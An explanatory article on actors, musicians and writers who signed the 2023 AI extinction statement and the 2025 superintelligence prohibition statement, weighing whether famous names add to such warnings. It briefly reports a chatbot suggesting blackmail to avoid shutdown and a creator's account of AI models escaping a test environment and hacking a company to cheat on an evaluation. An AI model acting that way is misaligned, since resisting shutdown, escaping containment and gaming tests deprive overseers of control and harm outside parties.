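# Actors, musicians and writers as signatories of statements on AI extinction and superintelligence

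## The statements and the artists who signed them

Since 2023, actors, musicians and writers have joined AI researchers in signing public statements about the most extreme risks of artificial intelligence. The two best known came from American non-profits. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The musician Grimes signed both, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

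People disagree about what a name like hers adds. Some think a famous signatory brings the warning to people who would never read a computer scientist, and shows that the worry reaches beyond one profession. Others think the danger is a technical question, and that only people with technical knowledge should sign statements about it. A third view is that artists sign on their own behalf, because AI will change their work and lives whether or not they understand how it works. Much depends on what the organisers asked people to endorse, whom they recruited, and how many artists signed. Performers have backed other appeals, such as a 2024 Hollywood letter for California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and the online creators' pledge on Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, but on the 2023 and 2025 lists their names appear alongside those of the field's leading researchers.

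### The 2023 statement on extinction

The first statement is 22 words long. Its signatories agree that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction risk is the chance that AI wipes out the human species, for instance because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The statement contains no probability, date or policy. Signatories only have to believe that the danger is real enough to deserve the sort of attention governments give to nuclear weapons.

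The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was deliberately brief. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree on it. In a preface, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. In philosophy and game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Researchers who are privately worried can stay silent for years if each expects the others to laugh. A public list changes that, since each person can see the other names and knows that everyone else can see them too.

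The organisers described the same aim in *Statement on AI Extinction*, their announcement on the forum LessWrong, as moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming extreme. In ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave as a reason that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

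Artists had almost no part in how the Center for AI Safety presented its list of signatories. ABC reported that the Center went public after persuading major figures in the industry to voice their concerns. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named fifteen signatories, none of them artists. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, authors of standard textbooks, three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and a former president of Estonia. The release also listed the professions in the coalition, from philosophers and legal scholars to nuclear and climate scientists, and again left out the arts. Its historical model was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. That comparison gives the job of warning to the people who build the technology, with no obvious role for musicians.

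Grimes was still on the list. The Center labelled nearly every name either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and she had the second label, with "Musician / Artist" as her title. That label covered more than celebrities. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also had it, as did Bill Gates, the chair of Stanford's computer science department and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent his career writing about the danger of extinction from AI. The sign-up form asked for a name, a work email, a title and an affiliation, and had one box for AI scientists to tick. Visitors to the site could therefore see who had signed as an AI scientist, but people who read five or six of the names in a newspaper could not.

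In 2024 the page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* listed all the signatories in one sequence, whatever their label, and the order shows whom the Center wanted visitors to see first. The page displayed 190 names, starting with Hinton and Bengio, before a button that revealed the rest. The author and podcaster Sam Harris was 164th, Grimes 165th and the actor and director Ramy Youssef 167th, so three of the 190 were creative signatories, or under two per cent. The count depends on who qualifies as a writer. Bill McKibben, best known for his books about the climate, appears as a scholar at Middlebury College, and Lex Fridman, best known as a podcaster, appears as an AI scientist at MIT. Including both of them and the former environmental journalist Andrew Revkin raises the figure only to six. Two more authors, David Kushner of *Rolling Stone* and Brian Christian, who wrote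 a book on AI safety called *The Alignment Problem*, appear further down the list of some 700 names.

The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatures at launch, so the list has roughly doubled since. By November 2026 the Center had retitled the page *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

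Grimes's signature is poor evidence that she was hostile to AI or had any grievance about what it does to artists. In the spring of 2023 she was one of its best-known enthusiasts in pop music. According to Uproxx's *AI Enthusiast Grimes Acknowledges*, published the day after her signature became public, she had invited other musicians to make songs with an AI version of her voice and had set up a platform for this. The first such collaboration, with the producer Kito, was already out. She had also said that she would like people to go on using her voice after her death. A person can enjoy what AI does for music today and still fear what a far more capable system might do later, and several of her fellow signatories ran the companies that were building such systems.

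### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, makes a much stronger demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea also has "strong public buy-in".

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both statements, described the second as less than a ban in the usual sense and more like a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading is generous, because the statement's two conditions let either scientists or the public keep the prohibition in force. Even if every scientist were satisfied, it would continue for as long as the public remained unwilling. Actors have no special standing on whether a machine is controllable, but their opinion on whether people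 want it built counts for as much as a professor's. The 2025 text therefore gives non-experts a role that the 2023 sentence does not.

People could sign the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence for different reasons. It mentions extinction only in the preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with economic obsolescence and includes loss of freedom and dignity and risks to national security. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched could sign in good faith out of worry about jobs or democracy. That wasn't possible with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, because it was entirely about extinction.

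In the institute's preamble, superintelligence means AI that would do far better than any person at "essentially all cognitive tasks". Its press release loosens this to "most" cognitive tasks, and CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* to "many tasks". The difference matters because software has beaten people at many tasks for years, and a ban on that would cover much of what is already on sale. The preamble's definition is limited to AI that would beat the best human at nearly every kind of mental work. The institute distinguishes this from AI "tools" for particular jobs, which it expects to bring great benefits in health and prosperity.

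Like the Center two years before, the institute wrote that it wanted to create common knowledge, this time of the experts and public figures "who oppose a rush to superintelligence". Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, told TIME that people already held these beliefs but did not feel free to say so aloud. He thought only a widespread realisation "among society at all its levels" would stop the companies. In its 2023 release, the Center had written mostly about scientists, companies and governments. Aguirre wanted to reach society as a whole, so it made sense to ask singers and film stars to sign.

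TIME also reported that the organisers kept the text minimal to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories. They had more than 700 names on the day of the announcement, so they had recruited privately beforehand. In its index of open letters, the Future of Life Institute dates the statement 22 September 2025, a month before the public launch, which would fit a month of private recruitment. The institute has not said in its publicity whom it approached first, or whether the scientists agreed before the actors did.

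The heads of the big AI companies, who had signed in 2023, did not sign this time. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* noted that Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared on the statement's website only in a collection of quotations about the dangers of superintelligence. At launch, TIME found one current OpenAI employee on the list, the researcher Leo Gao. The companies could accept that extinction deserved attention, but they could hardly endorse a prohibition on their stated goal. With their leaders absent, signatories from outside the industry received more of the publicity.

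The Future of Life Institute grouped its well-known signatories by kind and named artists in the headline of its press release. The release, Hardin's (2026) *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is dated 27 March 2026 but reports the launch as that day's news, so the text belongs to October 2025. Hardin groups the names under descriptions such as "AI pioneers", "evangelical leaders", "business trailblazers" and "artists". The institute's newsletter at the end of that October, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, used five groups: scientists, business leaders, people from AI companies, artists, and political or media figures. Both sort the signatories more finely than the two labels of 2023, and both give artists their own category, whereas the Center had included them in a remainder. Signatories could also explain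 themselves on the statement's website. PC Gamer's *One thing most of us seem to agree on* highlighted a comment that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt left underneath his signature.

The institute checks signatures on all its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each entry before publication. It marks a signature as "verified" only after direct contact with the person or a verifiable public declaration. It had reason to be careful, because false signatures on its March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had embarrassed it.

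### The creative signatories

The 2023 names in the table below come from the Center's list. For 2025, TheWrap named Gordon-Levitt, Stephen Fry, will.i.am, Kate Bush, Daniel Kwan and Grimes. The institute's newsletter adds Natasha Lyonne, and TIME and Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* include Yuval Noah Harari. A dash means that no reason from that person appears in the Center's list, the institute's publicity, or the reports in TIME and TheWrap.

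| Statement | Signatory | Known as | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Grimes | Musician | – |
| 2023 | Sam Harris | Author and podcaster | – |
| 2023 | Ramy Youssef | Actor and director | – |
| 2023 | David Kushner | Author and journalist | – |
| 2023 | Brian Christian | Author | – |
| 2025 | Joseph Gordon-Levitt | Actor and film-maker | Companies want a product that imitates people because it makes more money; specific tools would bring the benefits |
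| 2025 | Stephen Fry | Actor and writer | Nobody could understand or control such a power, and nobody needs it |
| 2025 | Yuval Noah Harari | Historian and author | It would probably break the system on which civilisation runs; controllable tools are enough |
| 2025 | will.i.am | Rapper and producer | – |
| 2025 | Kate Bush | Singer and songwriter | – |
| 2025 | Natasha Lyonne | Actor and film-maker | – |
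| 2025 | Daniel Kwan | Film director | – |
| 2025 | Grimes | Musician | – |

There are fewer writers than the table may suggest. Hardin's release, the newsletter and TheWrap's report mention nobody known mainly as a novelist or screenwriter. However, Fry has published novels, and Kwan co-wrote *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, the film he is best known for. Gordon-Levitt was working on a thriller about AI at the time. He had written the script with Kieran Fitzgerald, and the story with Fitzgerald and Lyonne, who also signed. Some other signatories are borderline cases. Meghan, Duchess of Sussex, was a television actor before her marriage, but Hardin lists her and Prince Harry as digital safety advocates.

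Only three of the eight artists who signed in 2025 gave a reason, and none of the three mentioned extinction. Fry came closest to the researchers' argument when he warned of a power that people "could neither understand nor control". Harari wrote about the breakdown of civilisation's "operating system", a claim about institutions that fits the subjects of his books. Gordon-Levitt objected to the companies' commercial motives. In a video on X he asked why they could not build one tool for curing diseases and another for national security, and answered that a single product that does everything will make more money. In his written comment he said that the companies would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies", and that this was what they meant by superintelligence. That definition is wrong, or at least is not the statement's, because it describes a chatbot or a video feed, and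 those already exist. In the video, he did accurately state the demand that there be no superintelligence until there is proof that it is safe and the public wants it.

All three also said they wanted AI for some purposes, or at least saw good in it. Grimes's position in 2023 was a more enthusiastic version of this common view.

Artists were barely more common on the 2025 list than on the 2023 one, but the institute gave them far more prominence than the Center had. The fairest measure of that prominence is their share of the signatories each organiser chose to advertise. The Center's 2023 press release named fifteen signatories, none of them artists. In 2025 Hardin named 25, of whom four (Fry, Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am and Harari) worked in creative fields, or 16 per cent. The institute's newsletter named 19, of whom five were artists, or 26 per cent. On the full lists, the share was tiny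 in both years. In 2023, five of about 700 signatories were authors or performers, which is less than one per cent. At the 2025 launch, at least eight of about 700 were artists, or about one per cent, and counting less famous artists would raise that figure.

### How many people signed in 2025

Reported signature totals vary widely, so each figure needs a date. On 22 October 2025 TIME reported more than 700. Engadget gave a slightly higher launch figure in the title of *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*, and TheWrap reported 1,500 and counting. By the end of the day the institute had announced more than 15,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total above 50,000, and by the end of October the institute reported about 65,000 ("over" in its newsletter's headline, "almost" in the text).

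The organisers recruited the first 700 or so signatories before the announcement. After that, anyone with an email address could sign, and the list grew to thousands within a day. The statement had become a public petition headed by famous names, so the institute's later totals show how widely the appeal spread, but not what share of signatories were experts or artists.

The two most recent figures conflict. In June 2026 the institute's index of open letters showed 134,015 signatures for the statement. In July 2026 the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had gathered through a parallel petition. The lower figure is more likely to come from an out-of-date counter than from the institute removing many invalid entries, because it is only slightly above the total for the end of October 2025. If so, the June figure is the better guide to the latest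 count.

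## The case that famous names help a warning

Neither the Center for AI Safety nor the Future of Life Institute seems to have published a full argument for asking actors and musicians to sign. The reasons they give in interviews, newsletters and press releases amount to three claims. Famous people reach audiences that researchers do not. A varied list shows that worry about AI extends beyond one profession or party. Other people find it easier to speak out once well-known people have done so. These claims are independent of each other, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

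### Reaching people who do not follow AI

The most striking figures on reach are for videos rather than signatures. ControlAI is a British non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the 2025 and 2026 videos on the group's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. A video the group paid a YouTube creator to make with it drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. An episode it sponsored on SciShow, the science channel of the author Hank Green, drew 1.8 million.

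Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, justified the spending by pointing to a "massive awareness gap with the public". Over a decade, donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading universities, think tanks and governments to take extinction seriously, but the public still ranked it last among its worries about AI. Technical vocabulary was part of the problem. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research group, told a room of creators in Berkeley that most people have never heard of "mesa-optimizers" and will not listen to anyone who talks about them. He had learned to tell strangers in bars and airports that "we might all die", which usually made them want to hear more.

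Creators also bring different audiences, which may matter more than audience size. Janet Oganah, who makes videos about AI and work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70 per cent of her followers are women, many of them from the African diaspora, and that they might not otherwise hear from AI safety researchers.

The same skills can distort the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views.

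The effect of these videos may not carry over to the signature lists. A sponsored video explains the danger for several minutes, whereas a signature is just a name, and the signatory's fans hear of it only if journalists report it or the signatory talks about it. Gordon-Levitt talked about his in 2025, but most of the other artists did not. A signature's one advantage is that the signatory has endorsed the text, while the maker of a sponsored video may not share the sponsor's belief. Green took ControlAI's sponsorship while leaning towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

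### Showing that the worry is widespread

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, that the argument had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds" before the 2025 list, and that the criticism had now gone "very mainstream". He had written to the heads of the big American AI companies but didn't expect them to sign, because he thought competition had trapped them. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. That partly explains why he wanted non-experts, since a stigma requires disapproval from a great many people, most of whom will never read computer scientists' arguments about the danger.

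Anthony Aguirre's reason had more to do with consent. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he said in Hardin's release. He was introducing the institute's opinion poll, but the point applies equally to the list of signatories. If the companies need humanity's permission, computer scientists are only a small share of the people who must give it. Neither man explained in these remarks why he wanted actors in particular.

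In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories "the broadest group to sign an open letter about AI safety in history". It noted that critics had dismissed the risks for lack of scientific and public support, and concluded that the list's breadth "demonstrates that opinions are changing". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also described a growing coalition, with strong concern on the religious right, and disclosed that the Future of Life Institute donates to Transformer's publisher.

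The Center's conclusion is too strong. The institute chose whom to approach, so the list shows only that it could find willing people in each camp, not how many others in those camps agreed or whether anybody had changed their mind. But a handful of varied names is enough to refute the narrower claim that only one sort of person worries about superintelligence. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the same statement, which makes the cause hard to call partisan.

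Artists contribute little to this kind of breadth. When the Center for AI Safety described the signatories, it mentioned Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists, religious leaders and political figures from left and right, but no performers or authors. O'Brien interpreted the presence of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement, which a British comic actor or a pop singer would be unlikely to attract.

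The pattern continued in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for keeping people in charge of AI. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, boasted of an alliance between Bannon, Beck, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders. Performers took part through their union, SAG-AFTRA, which endorsed the declaration alongside the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A union's endorsement is better evidence of what a profession thinks than the signatures of a few stars.

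### Making it easier to speak

Both organisers wanted to create common knowledge, and fame could matter most for that purpose. An official who privately fears superintelligence could learn from an anonymous survey that many colleagues do too, but not whether they had read the survey or would speak up in a meeting. When a film star signs a statement and the news spreads, an official who hears of it can assume that everyone else in the meeting has heard too. A professor's signature may be better evidence of danger, but an official can seldom assume that colleagues have heard about it.

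Critics thought the 2025 statement too vague to be worth this effort. The policy writer Dean Ball called it counterproductive and silly, and argued that any workable version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, a signatory who writes as thezvi, collected the replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can first establish that they care and work out a plan afterwards. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

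Alexander and Tegmark's position supports having artists as signatories, because people need no technical training to say what they do not want. Its weakness is that the common knowledge a statement creates can be no more precise than its text. A reader of the 2025 list learns that many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, but learns much less about how many expect extinction.

A lot can depend on one name, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten officials all privately think that superintelligence is dangerous, but each will say so only after a certain number of other people have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, who analysed models of this kind in the 1970s, called that number a person's threshold. One official has a threshold of zero and speaks first. Another has a threshold of one and follows. The other eight stay silent because their thresholds are all three or higher,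 and only two people have spoken.

Now a famous singer signs a statement, and all ten officials hear about it. She is the third person to speak, so the two officials with a threshold of three speak as well. That makes five people, which is enough for three more officials to join. The total is then eight, which is enough for the official who needs seven. Nine people are now speaking, including the singer. The last two officials need ten, so they stay silent.

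| Voices an official must see first | Officials with this threshold | Speak without the singer | Speak with the singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **2** | **8** |

The singer raises the number of officials who speak from two to eight because all ten have heard that she signed. Her opinion of AI plays no part. An unknown signatory would have the same effect if one of the two officials waiting for a third voice happened to notice, but no effect if only the two most cautious officials did. The result is also fragile, because if the two officials waiting for a third voice were waiting for a fourth instead, the singer's signature would not lead any more officials to speak.

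The example assumes that all ten officials are already worried, so the singer persuades nobody. It also assumes that they can all hear one another, that nobody falls silent again, and that no official finds the cause less respectable once a singer has joined. It simplifies common knowledge, since the officials react to what they have seen without considering what the others have seen. The most doubtful assumption is that officials count a singer's voice as equal to a colleague's, because she has no effect if they count only other officials.

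The rapid growth of the 2025 list after its launch is weak evidence of such a chain reaction, because the argument concerns people with something to lose, and most people risk very little by signing an online petition.

Employees of AI companies are a better test. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter to the US government about controlling the speed of AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, pointed out that many prominent leaders in AI had already supported having the ability to slow down. Two comments can't settle the matter, but they are consistent with insiders watching other insiders, as the common-knowledge argument predicts,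 even when no celebrity is involved.

### Team Human

The Center for AI Safety led with scientists in 2023, but by autumn 2026 it had put its name to Team Human, a campaign fronted by video creators. The campaign asks the public to sign a two-sentence statement. The first sentence is "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it." In the second, the signatories call, "alongside a chorus of experts", for a global slowdown through international agreements. The creators thus present themselves as relaying the experts' conclusions and claim no expertise of their own.

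The best-known signatory is Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos and has 83.1 million YouTube subscribers. Others include the animated science channel Kurzgesagt (25.6 million), Rebecca Zamolo (23.3 million), Preston (17.9 million) and The Infographics Show (15.5 million).

The campaign's site prominently features three creators' reasons for signing, which have little in common. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cited an incident in July 2026 in which, by his account, hundreds of AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company to cheat on an evaluation. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and out of concern for critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. Only the first reason is about losing control of AI, the subject of the statement. The campaign's list of complaints starts with fake content and scams,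 goes on to artists who must compete with copies of themselves, and ends with human extinction, the sole subject of the Center's 2023 statement.

Team Human advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers. That figure adds up the subscribers of each channel, so a viewer who follows the science channels Kurzgesagt, MinuteEarth and Kyle Hill is counted three times. Twenty-one of the channels add up to about 276 million. The number of separate accounts could be anything from 83.1 million, if everyone who follows the smaller channels also follows Rober, to the full 276 million. Nobody outside YouTube can tell where in that range it falls.

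Subscriber numbers are a poor guide to how many people hear a message. Spartz's channel has just over 300,000 subscribers, but his "murder" video drew 10 million views. If a creator with 20 million subscribers signs an online statement and never mentions it, the statement may reach almost none of them.

The campaign's plan is more concrete than its statement. The campaign wants governments to track the specialised chips that frontier AI requires, the United States and China to agree to slow down together, and an international watchdog to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Members of the public give a postcode when they sign, so that the campaign can send each signature to the right representative. The Center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. There seem to be no press reports of a delivery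 or of any response from lawmakers.

The 2023 and 2025 statements displayed well-known names as part of the message. Team Human instead uses famous people to recruit constituents, because a member of Congress may care little what Mark Rober thinks but more about what several thousand voters in the district think. Its success therefore depends on how many viewers sign, which the subscriber total doesn't measure.

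### When the companies asked for a slower pace

The case for famous names took shape when few people inside the AI companies would publicly call for restraint. That changed within a few weeks in 2026. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, in case the technology outpaced the people building it. Stan (2026) emphasised in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The number of signatories passed 1,200 within two days, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Team Human later put it above 1,300.

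The chief executives followed on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must pace its development of new models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as an opponent of a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' letter.

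These calls reduced what a famous outsider could add to the common-knowledge effect. In the invented example, the first singer brings out six more officials, a second would bring out the remaining two, and a third would bring out none. By September 2026, an engineer who had been afraid of looking foolish in 2023 could cite the head of almost any leading AI company, and so could a politician. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), a congresswoman demanding regulation in November could point to the companies' own staff instead of an actor, asking how many more of their engineers and scientists would have to warn the country.

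The value of reach probably fell too, though by less. Miotti complained of an awareness gap in April, but by September Berkowitz was saying that the public was panicking about doom scenarios and that legislators thought a crackdown would win votes. Musk and Altman are also celebrities. But many people who watch Rebecca Zamolo or Preston presumably don't follow business news, so a creator may still be the first person to raise the subject with them.

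The companies' change of position may have made signatories from outside the industry more useful. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies. That charge doesn't apply to Kate Bush and Stephen Fry, who have no AI models to protect from competitors. Creators who take money from safety groups are in a weaker position. The Future of Life Institute alone planned to spend $100,000 a month on digital media about AI safety, and Sacks had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

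The company leaders also asked for less than the prohibition that Fry, Bush and Gordon-Levitt called for in 2025. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, and the employees had requested only the means to slow down. Campaigners for a prohibition can now quote the companies on the danger, but they still have to find most of their supporters elsewhere.

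## The case that only experts should sign

In the hypothetical example of the ten officials, a singer's signature leads six more people to speak, and her opinion of AI does not influence them. Supporters of celebrity signatories would count that as a success. A critic can reply that six people changed what they say in public but nobody learned anything about the danger.

Critics argue that a warning's value depends on what its signatories know. Performers have no special knowledge of AI, so on this view their names add no evidence that the warning is true and may mislead people who mistake fame for authority. Some celebrities agree. In 2020 a reporter asked Jürgen Klopp, then the manager of Liverpool football club, about the spread of COVID-19. Archer, Alfano and Dennis quote his reply in *On the Uses and Abuses of Celebrity Epistemic Power*: "It's not important what famous people say." He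 left the subject to people with knowledge.

### What experts mean by signing

If a warning is worth what its signatories know, it matters that signatures on a long letter may not show what the signatories think. One example is the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, which concerned AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Within weeks, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, were asking early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early ones with ties to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, and they spoke to 21 people in person. The interviewees lived on five continents and included computer scientists, law professors and chief executives.

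Almost none of these experts had much hope of a pause when they signed the letter, and a large majority did not share its apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and the reasons given for it were both wrong. One signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that people never agree with everything in such a document, but that on average its sentiment matched his own.

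They signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and wanted companies, regulators and the public to take notice. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies a way to justify being cautious. Their own worries included misinformation, phishing emails, lost jobs, the treatment of low-paid content moderators and the power of a few large firms. Only a few saw extinction as the main concern. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that even a one per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

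The survey is a university course paper with a tiny, self-selected sample, as Struckman and Kupiec admit. It can't be used to estimate what share of expert signatories had such doubts, but it does show that a well-qualified person may sign a letter while rejecting most of what it says. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, published two months after the pause letter, left much less room for this because it was a single sentence about one danger.

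Baeza-Yates also told the students that he had expected the letter to make an impact "given the main signatories". So experts, too, consider who else is on a list when they decide whether to sign.

### Who has the relevant knowledge

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not, as critics suspect the performers of doing. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Vitamin manufacturers, who were making fortunes, paid for his campaign. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effect.

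Ballantyne thinks that experts need enough of their field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. People who realise that they lack either in someone else's field have a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence. He examines three defences. Trespassers may say that the other field has no evidence that matters, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He allows that skills sometimes carry over. In one experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But he argues that people often believe they have transferred a skill when they haven't, and that all three defences are usually hard to justify.

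By this standard, Stephen Fry went outside his expertise when he endorsed the 2025 statement. His warning in Hardin's release about a power beyond human control begins "by definition", but the statement defines superintelligence only by how well the AI performs. Whether people could control such a system is a research question that an actor's training does not help to settle, and the statement allows that scientists may one day agree that they can.

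However, Ballantyne's account is also a problem for the experts. Many questions are "hybridized", his term for those that need evidence or skills from several fields to answer reliably. Geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on what killed the dinosaurs, for instance. The risk of extinction from AI seems to be one of these questions. Computer scientists can judge whether a system is likely to escape its makers' control, but the outcome also depends on how companies compete, how governments react and how easily a machine could obtain weapons. A Turing Award winner who predicts what governments will do is therefore trespassing too. Ballantyne accepts one solution, which is to make a conditional claim, such as that AI will become dangerous if nobody restrains the companies. Another is to bring in more kinds of expert, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023 with its legal scholars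 and nuclear scientists, but neither solution gives a musician a reason to sign.

The line between experts and everyone else is also blurred. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes a strong sense of "expert" from a weak one. Experts in the strong sense know much of the truth about their subject and can apply it to new questions, while the weak sense requires only a thorough knowledge of the existing evidence and of what the leading researchers make of it. Brian Christian, a professional writer who wrote a book about AI safety, has a fair claim to be an expert in the weak sense. A rule that only AI researchers may sign would exclude him.

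Performers who know much less than Christian can still avoid trespassing. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, define a trespasser as someone without expertise who gives an opinion based on their own assessment of the evidence. A singer who signs because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have signed is instead relaying the experts' conclusions, as the Team Human creators do. Ballantyne writes mainly about scholars and leaves ordinary non-experts aside, but he says that lay people can responsibly accept an answer because experts vouch for it. Signing on that basis is respectable, but it means that the singer's name adds no evidence, which is the critic's next point.

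### How much each name adds

Readers who can't follow the technical arguments have to judge a warning in other ways. Goldman lists five clues: how well each side argues, how many other experts agree, what qualifications the experts have, what they stand to gain and how often they have been right before. The 2023 and 2025 statements contain almost no argument, so their readers depend mainly on who signed and what titles they hold.

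Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much someone's agreement supports a claim. In the rule's odds form, a reader starts with the odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

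In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence would escape human control, which is odds of 1 to 4. An expert would sign a warning with a probability of 60 per cent if the claim were true and 30 per cent if it were false, so one expert's signature doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33 per cent. If three experts reach their views separately and all sign, the original odds double three times to 8 to 4, and the reader should think the claim 67 per cent likely.

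An actor then signs because the three experts did. Once they have signed, the probability that he joins them is 10 per cent whether the claim is true or false. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so his signature leaves the reader's confidence in the claim at 67 per cent. The same would be true if he were more eager and both probabilities were 90 per cent. Goldman proved this result for anyone who is equally likely to echo a source whether the source is right or wrong. He compares such people to the followers of a guru, who add nothing to the guru's word however many of them there are.

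If two of the three experts signed only because the first did, their signatures also have a ratio of 1, and the reader's estimate should stay at 33 per cent. In a milder case, each copies the first expert half the time and judges alone the other half. Each then has an 80 per cent chance of signing if the claim is true and a 65 per cent chance if it is false, a ratio of about 1.23.

| Who signs | Likelihood ratios | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
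|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One expert | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
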